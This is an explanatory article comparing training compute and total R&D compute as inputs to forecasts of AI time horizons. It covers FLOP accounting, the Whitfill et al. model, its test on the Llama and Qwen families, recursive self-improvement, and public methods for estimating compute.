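# Training compute estimates versus total R&amp;D compute as inputs to forecasts of AI progress

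## What do training compute and R&D compute measure?

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce a particular AI model. Research and development (R&D) compute is the amount a developer uses to improve its models, including training the models it releases, experiments, trial runs and abandoned models. Forecasters of AI progress use both to measure how fast computing power has grown. AI systems improved quickly over years in which computing power also grew quickly, so predicting what would happen if that growth slowed requires an estimate of how fast it was. Training compute is easier to find for a single model, because developers publish some details and public databases collect estimates. R&D compute comes closer to the total a company used, but outsiders mostly have to estimate it from reports of spending.

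### Operations, chips and training runs

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. Compute is the total number of operations, not operations per second, as Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They give the example of an A100, an Nvidia AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at peak speed. Chips do less than this in practice because they spend part of their time waiting for memory or for each other. The fraction of peak speed that a workload achieves is called utilisation. It is typically 30–50% for big training runs, according to *Estimation*, the methods page for Epoch AI's large public database of AI models, so an A100 would more realistically perform 0.6 to 0.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

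Developers often report chip-hours instead of FLOP. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Multiplying chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and utilisation gives FLOP, and multiplying them by a rental price gives dollars. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 model, or $5.576 million at $2 per chip-hour.

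Nearly all of those hours, 2.664 million, went to pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The computer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, after each batch of text. Another 119,000 hours went to training V3 to handle longer inputs. The last 5,000 went to post-training, in which developers fine-tune the model on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the computer strengthens whatever led to success. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. It is no longer safe to assume that the share is so small. For OpenAI's o-series, models trained to reason at length before answering, Epoch AI allowed for post-training compute of anywhere from 1% to 30%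 of the underlying model's compute.

The final training run is the run, or series of runs, that directly produced a released model, including post-training. Training compute (C) is the compute used in final training runs. Experimental compute (E) is all other R&D compute. DeepSeek makes the same distinction in its count of 2.788 million GPU hours, which excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component to see what it contributes.

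### One company's year

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, performs 10 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year and releases one model.

| What the chips did | Compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of the released model | 0.75 | Training (C) |
| Post-training of the released model | 0.15 | Training (C) |
| Trial runs, mostly at small scale | 2.4 | Experimental (E) |
| Writing synthetic data, i.e. training examples made by a model | 0.9 | Experimental (E) |
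| Basic research | 0.8 | Experimental (E) |
| A large model that Larkfield never released | 1.0 | Experimental (E) |
| Answering customers' requests | 4.0 | Inference |

Larkfield's training compute (C) is 0.9 and its experimental compute (E) is 5.1, so its total R&D compute (E + C) is 6.0. Its training share, s_C, is 0.9 divided by 6.0, or 15%. These numbers are made up, but real companies have also had training shares below half. Denain and Wu (2026) found this at all three companies they examined in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

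R&D compute excludes the 4.0 that Larkfield uses for inference, or running a finished model, because that inference serves customers. Larkfield also does plenty of inference that counts as R&D, when a model writes synthetic data or attempts tasks during reinforcement learning. The exclusion matters for growth rates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the share used for R&D fell to roughly half. R&D compute therefore grew more slowly than the stock of chips, and a forecaster who used the stock as the measure would overstate the growth in R&D compute.

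Training's share of R&D compute also depends on the unit. Larkfield's 15% is a share of FLOP. Training's share of spending would probably be different, because Larkfield pays for chips by the hour whether they are busy or idle. Denain and Wu note that experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs than a final run does. If so, training would account for a smaller share of spending than of FLOP.

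### Items that change category

Real developers' compute is harder to categorize than Larkfield's, mostly because the line between C and E is unclear. Denain and Wu, for example, count synthetic data generation outside the final training run, but the European Commission includes much of it in training compute. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to add up training compute, chiefly to determine whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. For that purpose, the Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

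If all of Larkfield's synthetic data was for the released model, that rule counts the 0.9 used to generate it as training compute. Training compute then doubles to 1.8, and its share of total R&D compute rises from 15% to 30%, even though the computation performed is the same and the total is still 6.0.

The larger model that wrote the data may itself have taken a lot of compute to train. Suppose it was Larkfield's unreleased model, at 1.0, and Larkfield used it for distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The Commission excludes the training of such a parent model from the smaller model's total, and Denain and Wu count only the compute used specifically to train the released model. Under either rule the 1.0 stays in E, even though it exceeds everything in C and may explain much of the released model's quality.

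Nobody can classify failed runs and unreleased models until later. A run that Larkfield meant as its next flagship counts as training compute if the model comes out and as experimental compute if the managers cancel it. A run in autumn may also lead to a release in spring, in a different financial year. Denain and Wu account for the delay by matching a year's spending to models released one quarter later, which is reasonable but only a rule of thumb.

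Fine-tuning blurs the line in several ways:

- Heim and Koessler recommend counting pre-training alone, which would cut Larkfield's C from 0.9 to 0.75.
- Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning in a column of its own and includes the pre-trained base model in a model's total. Someone who adds up the entries for a base model and its fine-tuned descendants will count the base several times, a duplication that Denain and Wu take care to remove.
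- Post-training usually takes more than one attempt. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, describes repeated experiments to find the best settings for each base model, including a sweep of about 18 hours over different learning rates with 64 chips per job. Only the version that survives belongs in C.

### Capability, algorithms and the need for a growth rate

The measure of AI progress used here is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes seconds, and one of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. AI models then attempted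 the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve for each model relating its chance of success to the time a human needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled about every 207 days. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage by how long they take humans, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours.

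Algorithmic progress is growth in the capability that developers get from a given amount of training compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B or better, although Llama took eleven times as many chip-hours to train (30.84 million) and used better chips. Researchers find such savings largely by running experiments, so algorithmic progress also depends on experimental compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats algorithms as a multiplier on training compute and estimates that the multiplier grew about 3.5-fold a year, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

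Forecasts of AI progress need to account for compute because its growth may slow. If it were sure to keep growing at its past rate, a forecaster could simply extend the historical trend in time horizons. Epoch AI notes that annual investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion, and that the faster build-out needed for continued scaling implies dramatic economic changes. To estimate how a slowdown would affect capabilities, Whitfill and colleagues calculate how much time horizons grew per unit of past compute growth, then apply that ratio to slower future growth. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending, extended beyond 2030, they project a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029.

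Past compute growth is the denominator of that ratio, so an error in estimating it causes an error in the forecast. Suppose the horizon doubled twice a year, and forecasters estimate that compute also doubled twice a year. If compute growth now slows to one doubling a year, they will forecast one doubling of the horizon a year. But if compute actually doubled three times a year in the past, each compute doubling contributed less than they thought, and the correct forecast is only two-thirds of a horizon doubling a year.

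The numerator has problems too. According to METR (2026), the estimate of a single model's horizon has had an error of about a factor of two in either direction, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

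Capabilities also depend on factors other than compute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving at close to twice their earlier pace (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's development work. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. If METR is right, the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth may no longer hold at Anthropic, even with accurate measurements of compute.

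### Three routes to the compute figure

A forecaster who nonetheless wants the ratio has to get past compute growth from somewhere, and there are three ways to do it:

1. Take training compute from public estimates of individual models, and infer experimental compute from it.
2. Take experimental compute, and infer training compute from it.
3. Take total R&D compute, and use it directly.

Inferring one component from the other requires the proportionality assumption that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, so the training share stays constant. If Larkfield's training compute rises from 0.9 to 2.7 the following year, an outsider would conclude under this assumption that its experimental compute also tripled, from 5.1 to 15.3. The outsider can infer the growth rate without knowing that the training share is 15%, as long as the share is constant.

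Companies rarely publish their experimental compute, so forecasters can seldom start from it. The closest available data are press reports that gave separate "training" and "research" compute costs for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI could not tell how OpenAI distinguishes the two and merged them into a single R&D figure of $5 billion. In practice, forecasters choose between public training estimates and the R&D total.

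An appendix to the paper by Whitfill and colleagues compares training compute with total R&D compute as inputs to their forecast. They used the total, building a series of OpenAI's R&D compute from its US tax filings and Epoch AI's data and converting the dollars into FLOP. They "suspect that this is more accurate than using training compute estimates" and then inferring experimental compute by proportionality. Their reason is that R&D compute is by definition the sum of its training and experimental parts, so the total includes both. They do not test this suspicion by running the forecast both ways, nor do they estimate the error of either measure.

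The suspicion has some merit, since Larkfield's training compute doubled when the rule for synthetic data changed, while its total R&D compute stayed the same. But the data on training compute are better. Whitfill and colleagues say that the best available evidence of steady compute growth is for training compute, and that their conversion from dollars to FLOP involves guesswork about chips, prices and utilisation. Using the total also does not fully remove the proportionality assumption. In their model, training compute raises the time horizon directly, while experimental compute raises it through better algorithms. A single total can stand in for both only under certain conditions, the simplest being that both grow at the same rate.

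## How does a forecast turn compute into future capability?

Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on two equations, one relating a model's time horizon to its training compute and algorithms, and another relating progress in algorithms to experimental compute. Together, the equations imply that if a developer's R&D compute grows half as fast as before, its models' time horizon will also grow half as fast.

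### Effective compute

The first equation is:

Y = F(AC)

Y is the 50% time horizon in minutes, and C is training compute in FLOP. A is the algorithmic multiplier, which doubles if a new method lets developers build an equally good model with half the FLOP. Forecasters call the product AC effective compute. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon, and at this stage Whitfill and colleagues assume only that it is smooth enough to have a slope.

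A forecast of growth needs this equation in terms of growth rates. The growth rate of a quantity, g, is the yearly change in its natural logarithm, so something that doubles every year has a g of 0.69 and something that triples has a g of 1.10. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. Effective compute therefore grows at g_C + g_A, and the horizon grows at:

g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A)

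The horizon elasticity, γ (gamma), is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If γ were 0.5, a developer would have to quadruple training compute to double the horizon.

### Progress from experiments

The second equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 modelled how research adds to a stock of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

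The left side is the speed at which the algorithmic multiplier rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is experimental compute, and the exponent λ (lambda) sets how strongly it affects that speed. At λ = 1, doubling experimental compute doubles the speed, and at lower values some of the extra experiments are wasted. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better.

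Suppose λ and β are both 1. A developer that uses the same amount of experimental compute every year then adds the same amount to A every year. If A goes from 1 to 2 in the first year, it goes to 3 in the second and 4 in the third, so annual growth falls from 100% to 50% to 33%. To keep doubling A every year, the developer has to double its experimental compute every year.

The general case works the same way. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate, g_A, proportional to E^λ divided by A^β. This rate is steady when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that λg_E = βg_A, or:

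g_A = r·g_E

Here r is λ/β, the long-run return to research. If algorithms improve faster than this for a while, the denominator outgrows the numerator and progress slows again. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any such gap closes within months because compute is growing so quickly. They ignore this adjustment period and the delay between obtaining chips and releasing a model, so a slowdown in compute would take somewhat longer to affect time horizons than their model implies.

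Substituting r·g_E for g_A in the horizon equation gives:

g_Y = γ(g_C + r·g_E)

### From two kinds of compute to one

At this point the forecaster still needs two growth rates, one for training compute and one for experimental compute. Under the proportionality assumption, C, E and E + C all grow at the same rate, so Whitfill and colleagues replace both g_C and g_E with g_(E+C):

g_Y = γ(1 + r)·g_(E+C)

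A forecaster who prefers public estimates of training compute can use g_C in the same place in the equation. Any difference between the two numbers comes from errors in the data or from a change in the training share, which adds an error term.

The formula is useful for forecasting only if γ and r stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues derive a constant γ from the steady growth rates of the horizon and R&D compute from 2019 to 2025. A constant γ makes F a power law, so ten times the effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor whether the horizon starts at a minute or a day.

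But two steady trends are weak evidence that one causes the other. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will have a constant ratio between their growth rates, even if they are unrelated. A better test would compare models that differ in compute but not in algorithms.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Developers often release families of models that differ in size but share their training methods. Meta's Llama 3.1 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 starts at 0.5 billion. Within each family A is roughly fixed, so the larger models' longer horizons should come almost entirely from compute. If the forecasting model is right, a plot of horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes gives a straight line for each family. The lines should be parallel, since better algorithms move a line up without changing its slope.

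Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores, using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). When only an overall score is available, METR assumes that an AI's success rate falls with task length as steeply as it does on average in METR's tasks. It then finds the horizon that would produce the observed score, given how long the questions take humans. METR warns of large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length, a concern for model families with such a wide range of sizes. For Llama, Whitfill and colleagues also had horizons measured directly on METR's tasks, but they advise giving these less weight because they were measured less carefully than METR's usual ones.

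They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The shared slope explained about 91% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels (R² = 0.906). If the points had fallen on perfectly straight, parallel lines, R² would have been 1.

The lines levelled off somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained all three Llama models on the same body of text, so the smallest saw far more text per parameter than the largest. The ratio of text to parameters was probably steadier among the models in METR's historical trend. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this with the Chinchilla formula, which predicts a model's performance from its number of parameters and amount of training data. They replaced each model's actual compute with the minimum needed to reach the same performance with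 the best balance of parameters and data. This raised the R² to 0.949.

The estimated value of γ, the exponent relating the horizon to training compute, is about 0.454. If algorithms don't improve, ten times the training compute therefore makes the horizon 2.8 times longer, and making the horizon ten times longer requires about 160 times the compute.

The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but rests on only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive, partly because some of the levelling off may be real. When they let γ decline as compute grows, their forecast has longer delays. They also note that a constant γ is compatible with other models of AI progress. Meta and Alibaba did not train these two families to reason at length before answering, whereas the models that now have the longest horizons are trained to do so.

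The result agrees fairly well with OpenAI's history. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives figures for OpenAI that imply an r of about 0.95. With γ at 0.454, γ(1 + r) is 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89, so the horizon should grow about 0.89 times as fast as R&D compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' data for OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, the two grew at nearly the same rate. At the predicted rate, if Larkfield tripled its R&D compute, its horizon would become about 2.6 times longer.

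The numbers match well given how different their sources are, but r is uncertain enough that some of the agreement may be luck. Ho and Whitfill assumed that algorithms improve about threefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a newer estimate of tenfold a year, which would raise r to about 2 and the predicted ratio to about 1.4.

### From past growth to dates

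The forecast itself requires neither γ nor r, because the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth already contains both:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × future compute growth ÷ past compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues take the past ratio from OpenAI alone because it has the longest record of both quantities. Their web tool applies the rule to any path of future compute, in FLOP or dollars.

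Compute growth may slow, partly because larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent up to $30 million of chips with almost no wait. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three, and a new $300 billion chip factory takes four to five.

Whitfill and colleagues base their main scenario on an OpenAI spending projection that *The Information* reported in September 2025. The projection ends in 2030, and they assume that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that. They also assume that the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps increasing as it did from 2018 to 2025. In this scenario, compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

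The delay is longer for more distant milestones. A one-week time horizon at 50% reliability comes about two years later than a simple extension of the trend predicts, and a one-month horizon at 50% reliability comes four years later, in 2033. A one-month horizon at 80% reliability comes seven years later than the trend predicts.

The slowdown delays the 80% milestone more than the 50% milestone because AI models reach it later, so more of the growth happens at the slower rate. In an earlier version of their METR study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons. A model with a one-month horizon at 50% therefore needs another 2.3 doublings to reach one month at 80%. At the historical rate of one doubling every 207 days, that takes 1.3 years. In the slowdown scenario it takes about three years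 longer, or 4.3 years in total, which implies that the horizon is by then growing at roughly a third of its old rate. That figure is approximate because the published delays are in whole years.

The delay also depends on the starting trend. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, the horizon has doubled every four months since 2024, and at that rate AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) by the end of 2027. Compute growth slows only after that in Whitfill and colleagues' scenario, so the slowdown would hardly delay this milestone at 50% reliability.

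A separate argument on the forum page for *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* is based on data-centre construction instead of OpenAI's spending. In its projection, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability by 2030–2032, but not at 80%. Compute then grows more slowly, because a single five-gigawatt campus would already cost about $200 billion. Both ways of projecting compute therefore suggest that a slowdown is much more likely to delay the 80% milestone than the 50% one.

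### Algorithms that need scale

Multiplying A and C implies that a better algorithm helps a small training run as much as a large one, which is not always true. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a language model needs. Its benefits were not obvious in 2019, when researchers tested it mainly on small models and memory was not a major constraint, but it became important as models grew.

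Cunningham and colleagues cite broader evidence from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who estimate that pre-training algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models. If these estimates are right, some of the progress that Whitfill and colleagues attribute to experiments depended on larger training runs. The equation would then give too little weight to training compute and too much to experimental compute.

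This makes little difference to a forecast in which growth in training compute and experiment compute slows together, since the total effect of compute is the same. It would matter a lot if a company kept expanding its experiments but stopped enlarging its training runs.

### Human and AI researchers

People also improve algorithms, but the second equation includes only compute. Whitfill and colleagues defend this as plausible if compute is the main bottleneck, and as a way to keep the model simple. In an appendix they add researchers, replacing E^λ with (E^(1−α) L^α)^λ. L is the amount of human research labour and α (alpha) is its weight in the research effort. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function, and it allows more of one input to make up partly for less of the other. Long-run progress in algorithms becomes:

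g_A = r[(1 − α)g_E + α·g_L]

If hiring slows as much as compute, halving compute growth still halves horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues find such a slowdown in hiring plausible because the same investment pays for both. If hiring continues at its old pace, they calculate that halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45%, using an α of 0.67 and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI.

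They seem to have assigned the 0.67 to labour when it belongs to compute. In the article by Ho and Whitfill that they cite for it, 0.67 is the weight of compute, based on a guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending, which leaves 0.33 for labour. If compute has been growing at a g of 1.3, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, the reduction is about 42% with labour at 0.67 and about 47% with labour at 0.33. The correction therefore brings the reduction closer to the main model's 50%, and human labour makes little difference with either weight.

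AI labour could make a bigger difference, because companies can expand it much faster than they can hire people. But with the corrected weights, research labour would have to grow almost 50-fold a year to offset a halving of compute growth.

Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so its growth does not mean that OpenAI's total research labour grew 100-fold.

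All of this also depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which the Cobb–Douglas function fixes by assumption. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by fitting two versions of a more flexible function to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

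The choice of compute measure also matters when AI systems do research. A company's total R&D compute includes the chips that run these systems, while estimates of training compute leave them out. Neither measure captures improvements in how well the systems do research.

### Self-sustaining progress

Better AI researchers could find better algorithms, which would produce still better AI researchers. If this loop were strong enough, progress would keep accelerating without additional compute. This is usually called a software-only singularity or a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes it by assumption, because experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress and better algorithms do not add compute. They acknowledge this and say their forecast holds only while compute is the bottleneck, or until such a singularity begins.

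Researchers disagree about how long that would be. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that there is a good chance compute would not slow an explosion until its late stages. Ho and Whitfill show how much the answer depends on the role of compute. If research needed only the labour of AI researchers, an r above 1 would be enough for an explosion, and estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. If research also needs experimental compute, and the two combine in the Cobb–Douglas form, r times the weight of labour has to exceed 1. With their figures for OpenAI, that product is only about 0.3.

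Whitfill has since helped Cunningham and colleagues write a model that includes the loop. They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI and ask how much a one-point rise must increase research productivity for progress to sustain itself. They take the return to research to be about 1. Epoch AI's work on the index and training compute implies that each additional point takes roughly 15% more compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the index as extra compute does, so a point also takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency, but they warn that this may not hold if algorithms improve faster at large scale. The threshold is therefore a productivity gain of about 15% per point. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents arrived is 9%, which is below the threshold but rising.

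A loop of that strength would change the ratio of capability growth to compute growth. At 9% per point, each 1% improvement in capability, expressed as effective compute, leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, which leads to another of 0.35%, and so on. In the long run, a given rate of compute growth would produce about 2.4 times as much progress as without the loop. Halving the growth of compute and every other outside input would still halve the growth of capability. But most of OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025 comes from before coding agents were very useful, so a forecast based on the past ratio would put the milestones too late.

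Above the threshold, capability would accelerate even with constant compute, and more accurate compute data would not fix the forecast. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by Whitfill and Cunningham, lists several things that could stop this acceleration, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

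## How is a model's training compute estimated from public sources?

Some developers publish a model's training compute in FLOP. Others publish only a few details, such as the number of parameters or chips, and outsiders calculate the total from those. They can count the operations that training required, or multiply the time the chips ran by their speed. If a developer publishes too little for either method, outsiders can make a rougher estimate from the model's benchmark scores.

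### Counting operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters on every token, the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If developers train on the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, the forward pass makes a prediction and takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass then finds how each parameter should change. It needs two calculations of about the same size as the forward pass, one for the parameters and one to carry the error back to the previous layer, so it takes 4 operations per parameter.

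OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3's training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, the ones that process a given token. Suppose Larkfield's released model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 250 billion of them on each token, and was trained on 50 trillion tokens. Its pre-training compute is 6 × 250 billion × 50 trillion, or 0.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using all 2 trillion parameters would make the estimate eight times too high. If Larkfield published only the total parameter count, outsiders would have to guess the active number.

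The formula is still standard. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses it to compare a dozen open models. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, comes to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The 6 × N × D formula is less accurate for small models, because a larger share of their parameters isn't used in arithmetic. Embeddings, for instance, are tables in which the computer looks up the numbers that represent each token. The original 2017 transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about 210 million parameters, 62 million of them in embedding tables. Epoch AI added up that model's operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while 6 × N × D gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, an embedding table is well under 1% of the total, so including it has a negligible effect on the estimate.

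### Counting chip-hours

The other formula needs no information about the model itself:

C ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The manufacturer publishes a chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format. According to NVIDIA, its H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers (BF16) and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers (FP8). An outsider who guesses the wrong format gets the peak speed wrong by a factor of two.

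Utilisation is harder to find. Epoch AI cites figures of 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, so utilisation has differed by more than a factor of two even between large companies' training runs. When developers publish no figure, Epoch AI looks at similar models from the same period.

Image GPT, an early OpenAI image model, shows how much guesswork estimating training compute can involve. OpenAI said that the largest version trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). Epoch AI found no information on the number format, so it assumed a 16-bit format because a large company had trained the model in 2020. It also assumed 30% utilisation, which gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the estimate would have been 10.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

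Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the data for both methods, because that requires no guess about utilisation. It tried both methods on a few models, and the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to compare the methods in detail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and a utilisation of 38–43%, depending on the stage of pre-training. The model card, the description published alongside the model, lists chip-hours of 30.84 million on H100s. This figure is from the copy of the card in Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, a repackaged version of the model.

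| Method | Calculation | Result (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, standard formula | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 |
| Operations, using NVIDIA's count per passage | 2.17 × 10¹⁶ for every 8,192 tokens | 4.1 |
| Chip-hours, 41% utilisation | 30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.41 | 4.5 |
| Chip-hours, 30% utilisation | as above, × 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Chip-hours, 50% utilisation | as above, × 0.50 | 5.5 |

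Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This matches the standard formula (6 × parameters × training tokens) so closely that Meta probably used the formula to calculate it. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the formula is accurate. Chip-hours provide a better check. Multiplying them by the chips' peak speed and by 41%, the utilisation Meta measured on 16,384 chips during the main stage of training, gives a total about 19% higher than Meta's figure.

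Part of the gap arises because the standard formula omits some of the operations in attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same passage. The number of operations in this step depends on the length of the passage as well as the size of the model. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer formulas, applied to Llama's design, put the omitted operations at about 8% for passages of 8,192 tokens, close to the 9% by which NVIDIA's count exceeds the standard formula.

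The rest of the difference may come from the chip hours. Meta measured utilisation while training was running normally, but the card's figure includes all the chip time training required. When a chip fails, the others wait, and then the chips have to repeat any work done since the last saved copy. The hours may also include some post-training, while the 15.6 trillion tokens cover only pre-training.

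An outsider with only the model card would have estimated the compute nearly as well. The card lists "15T+" tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵. It doesn't list utilisation, but assuming the usual 30–50% gives a chip-hour estimate of 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵. Mistakenly using the chip's FP8 speed would have caused a bigger error, because it doubles every estimate made from chip-hours.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

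When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the other model's score. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, tests the curves on scores left out of the fit, and takes into account what it knows about the developer's computing resources.

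The method is least precise near the top of the curve, where more compute barely raises the score. On a hypothetical benchmark, models might score 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP, 88% at 10²⁵ and 98% at 10²⁶. A rise from 49% to 51% would then imply about 10% more compute, but a rise from 97% to 99% would imply 3.6 times as much. The strongest models' compute is therefore the hardest to estimate, unless the benchmarks are difficult enough. These models may also have used more compute than any model with a known total, and estimating it would then mean extending the curve beyond the data.

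Better algorithms cause a different error, an overestimate of training compute. Suppose Larkfield finds a method that halves the compute needed for a given score, and uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its model. The model's scores will match those of an older model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the curve will give an estimate of 1.8 × 10²⁶. In the forecasting equation Y = F(AC), this is an estimate of effective compute, AC, but the forecaster wanted C alone.

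The error in growth rates could be very large. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year and an estimator kept comparing new models with the same old ones, compute would appear to grow 14-fold a year. Epoch AI reduces the error by choosing comparison models with similar algorithms. For leading language models of 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

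These estimates cannot show how compute affects capability. They will closely track benchmark scores because Epoch AI assumed that relationship when it made them. Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them from such studies, and its database has a field for the estimation method so that they can. The test on Llama and Qwen avoids this circularity because its compute figures come from the models' parameter and token counts.

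### Epoch AI's database

Forecasters who use training compute mostly rely on Epoch AI's database of 3,731 models. *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, shows how often each kind of information is available.

| Information | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
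| Fine-tuning compute | 260 | 7% |
| Utilisation | 63 | 2% |

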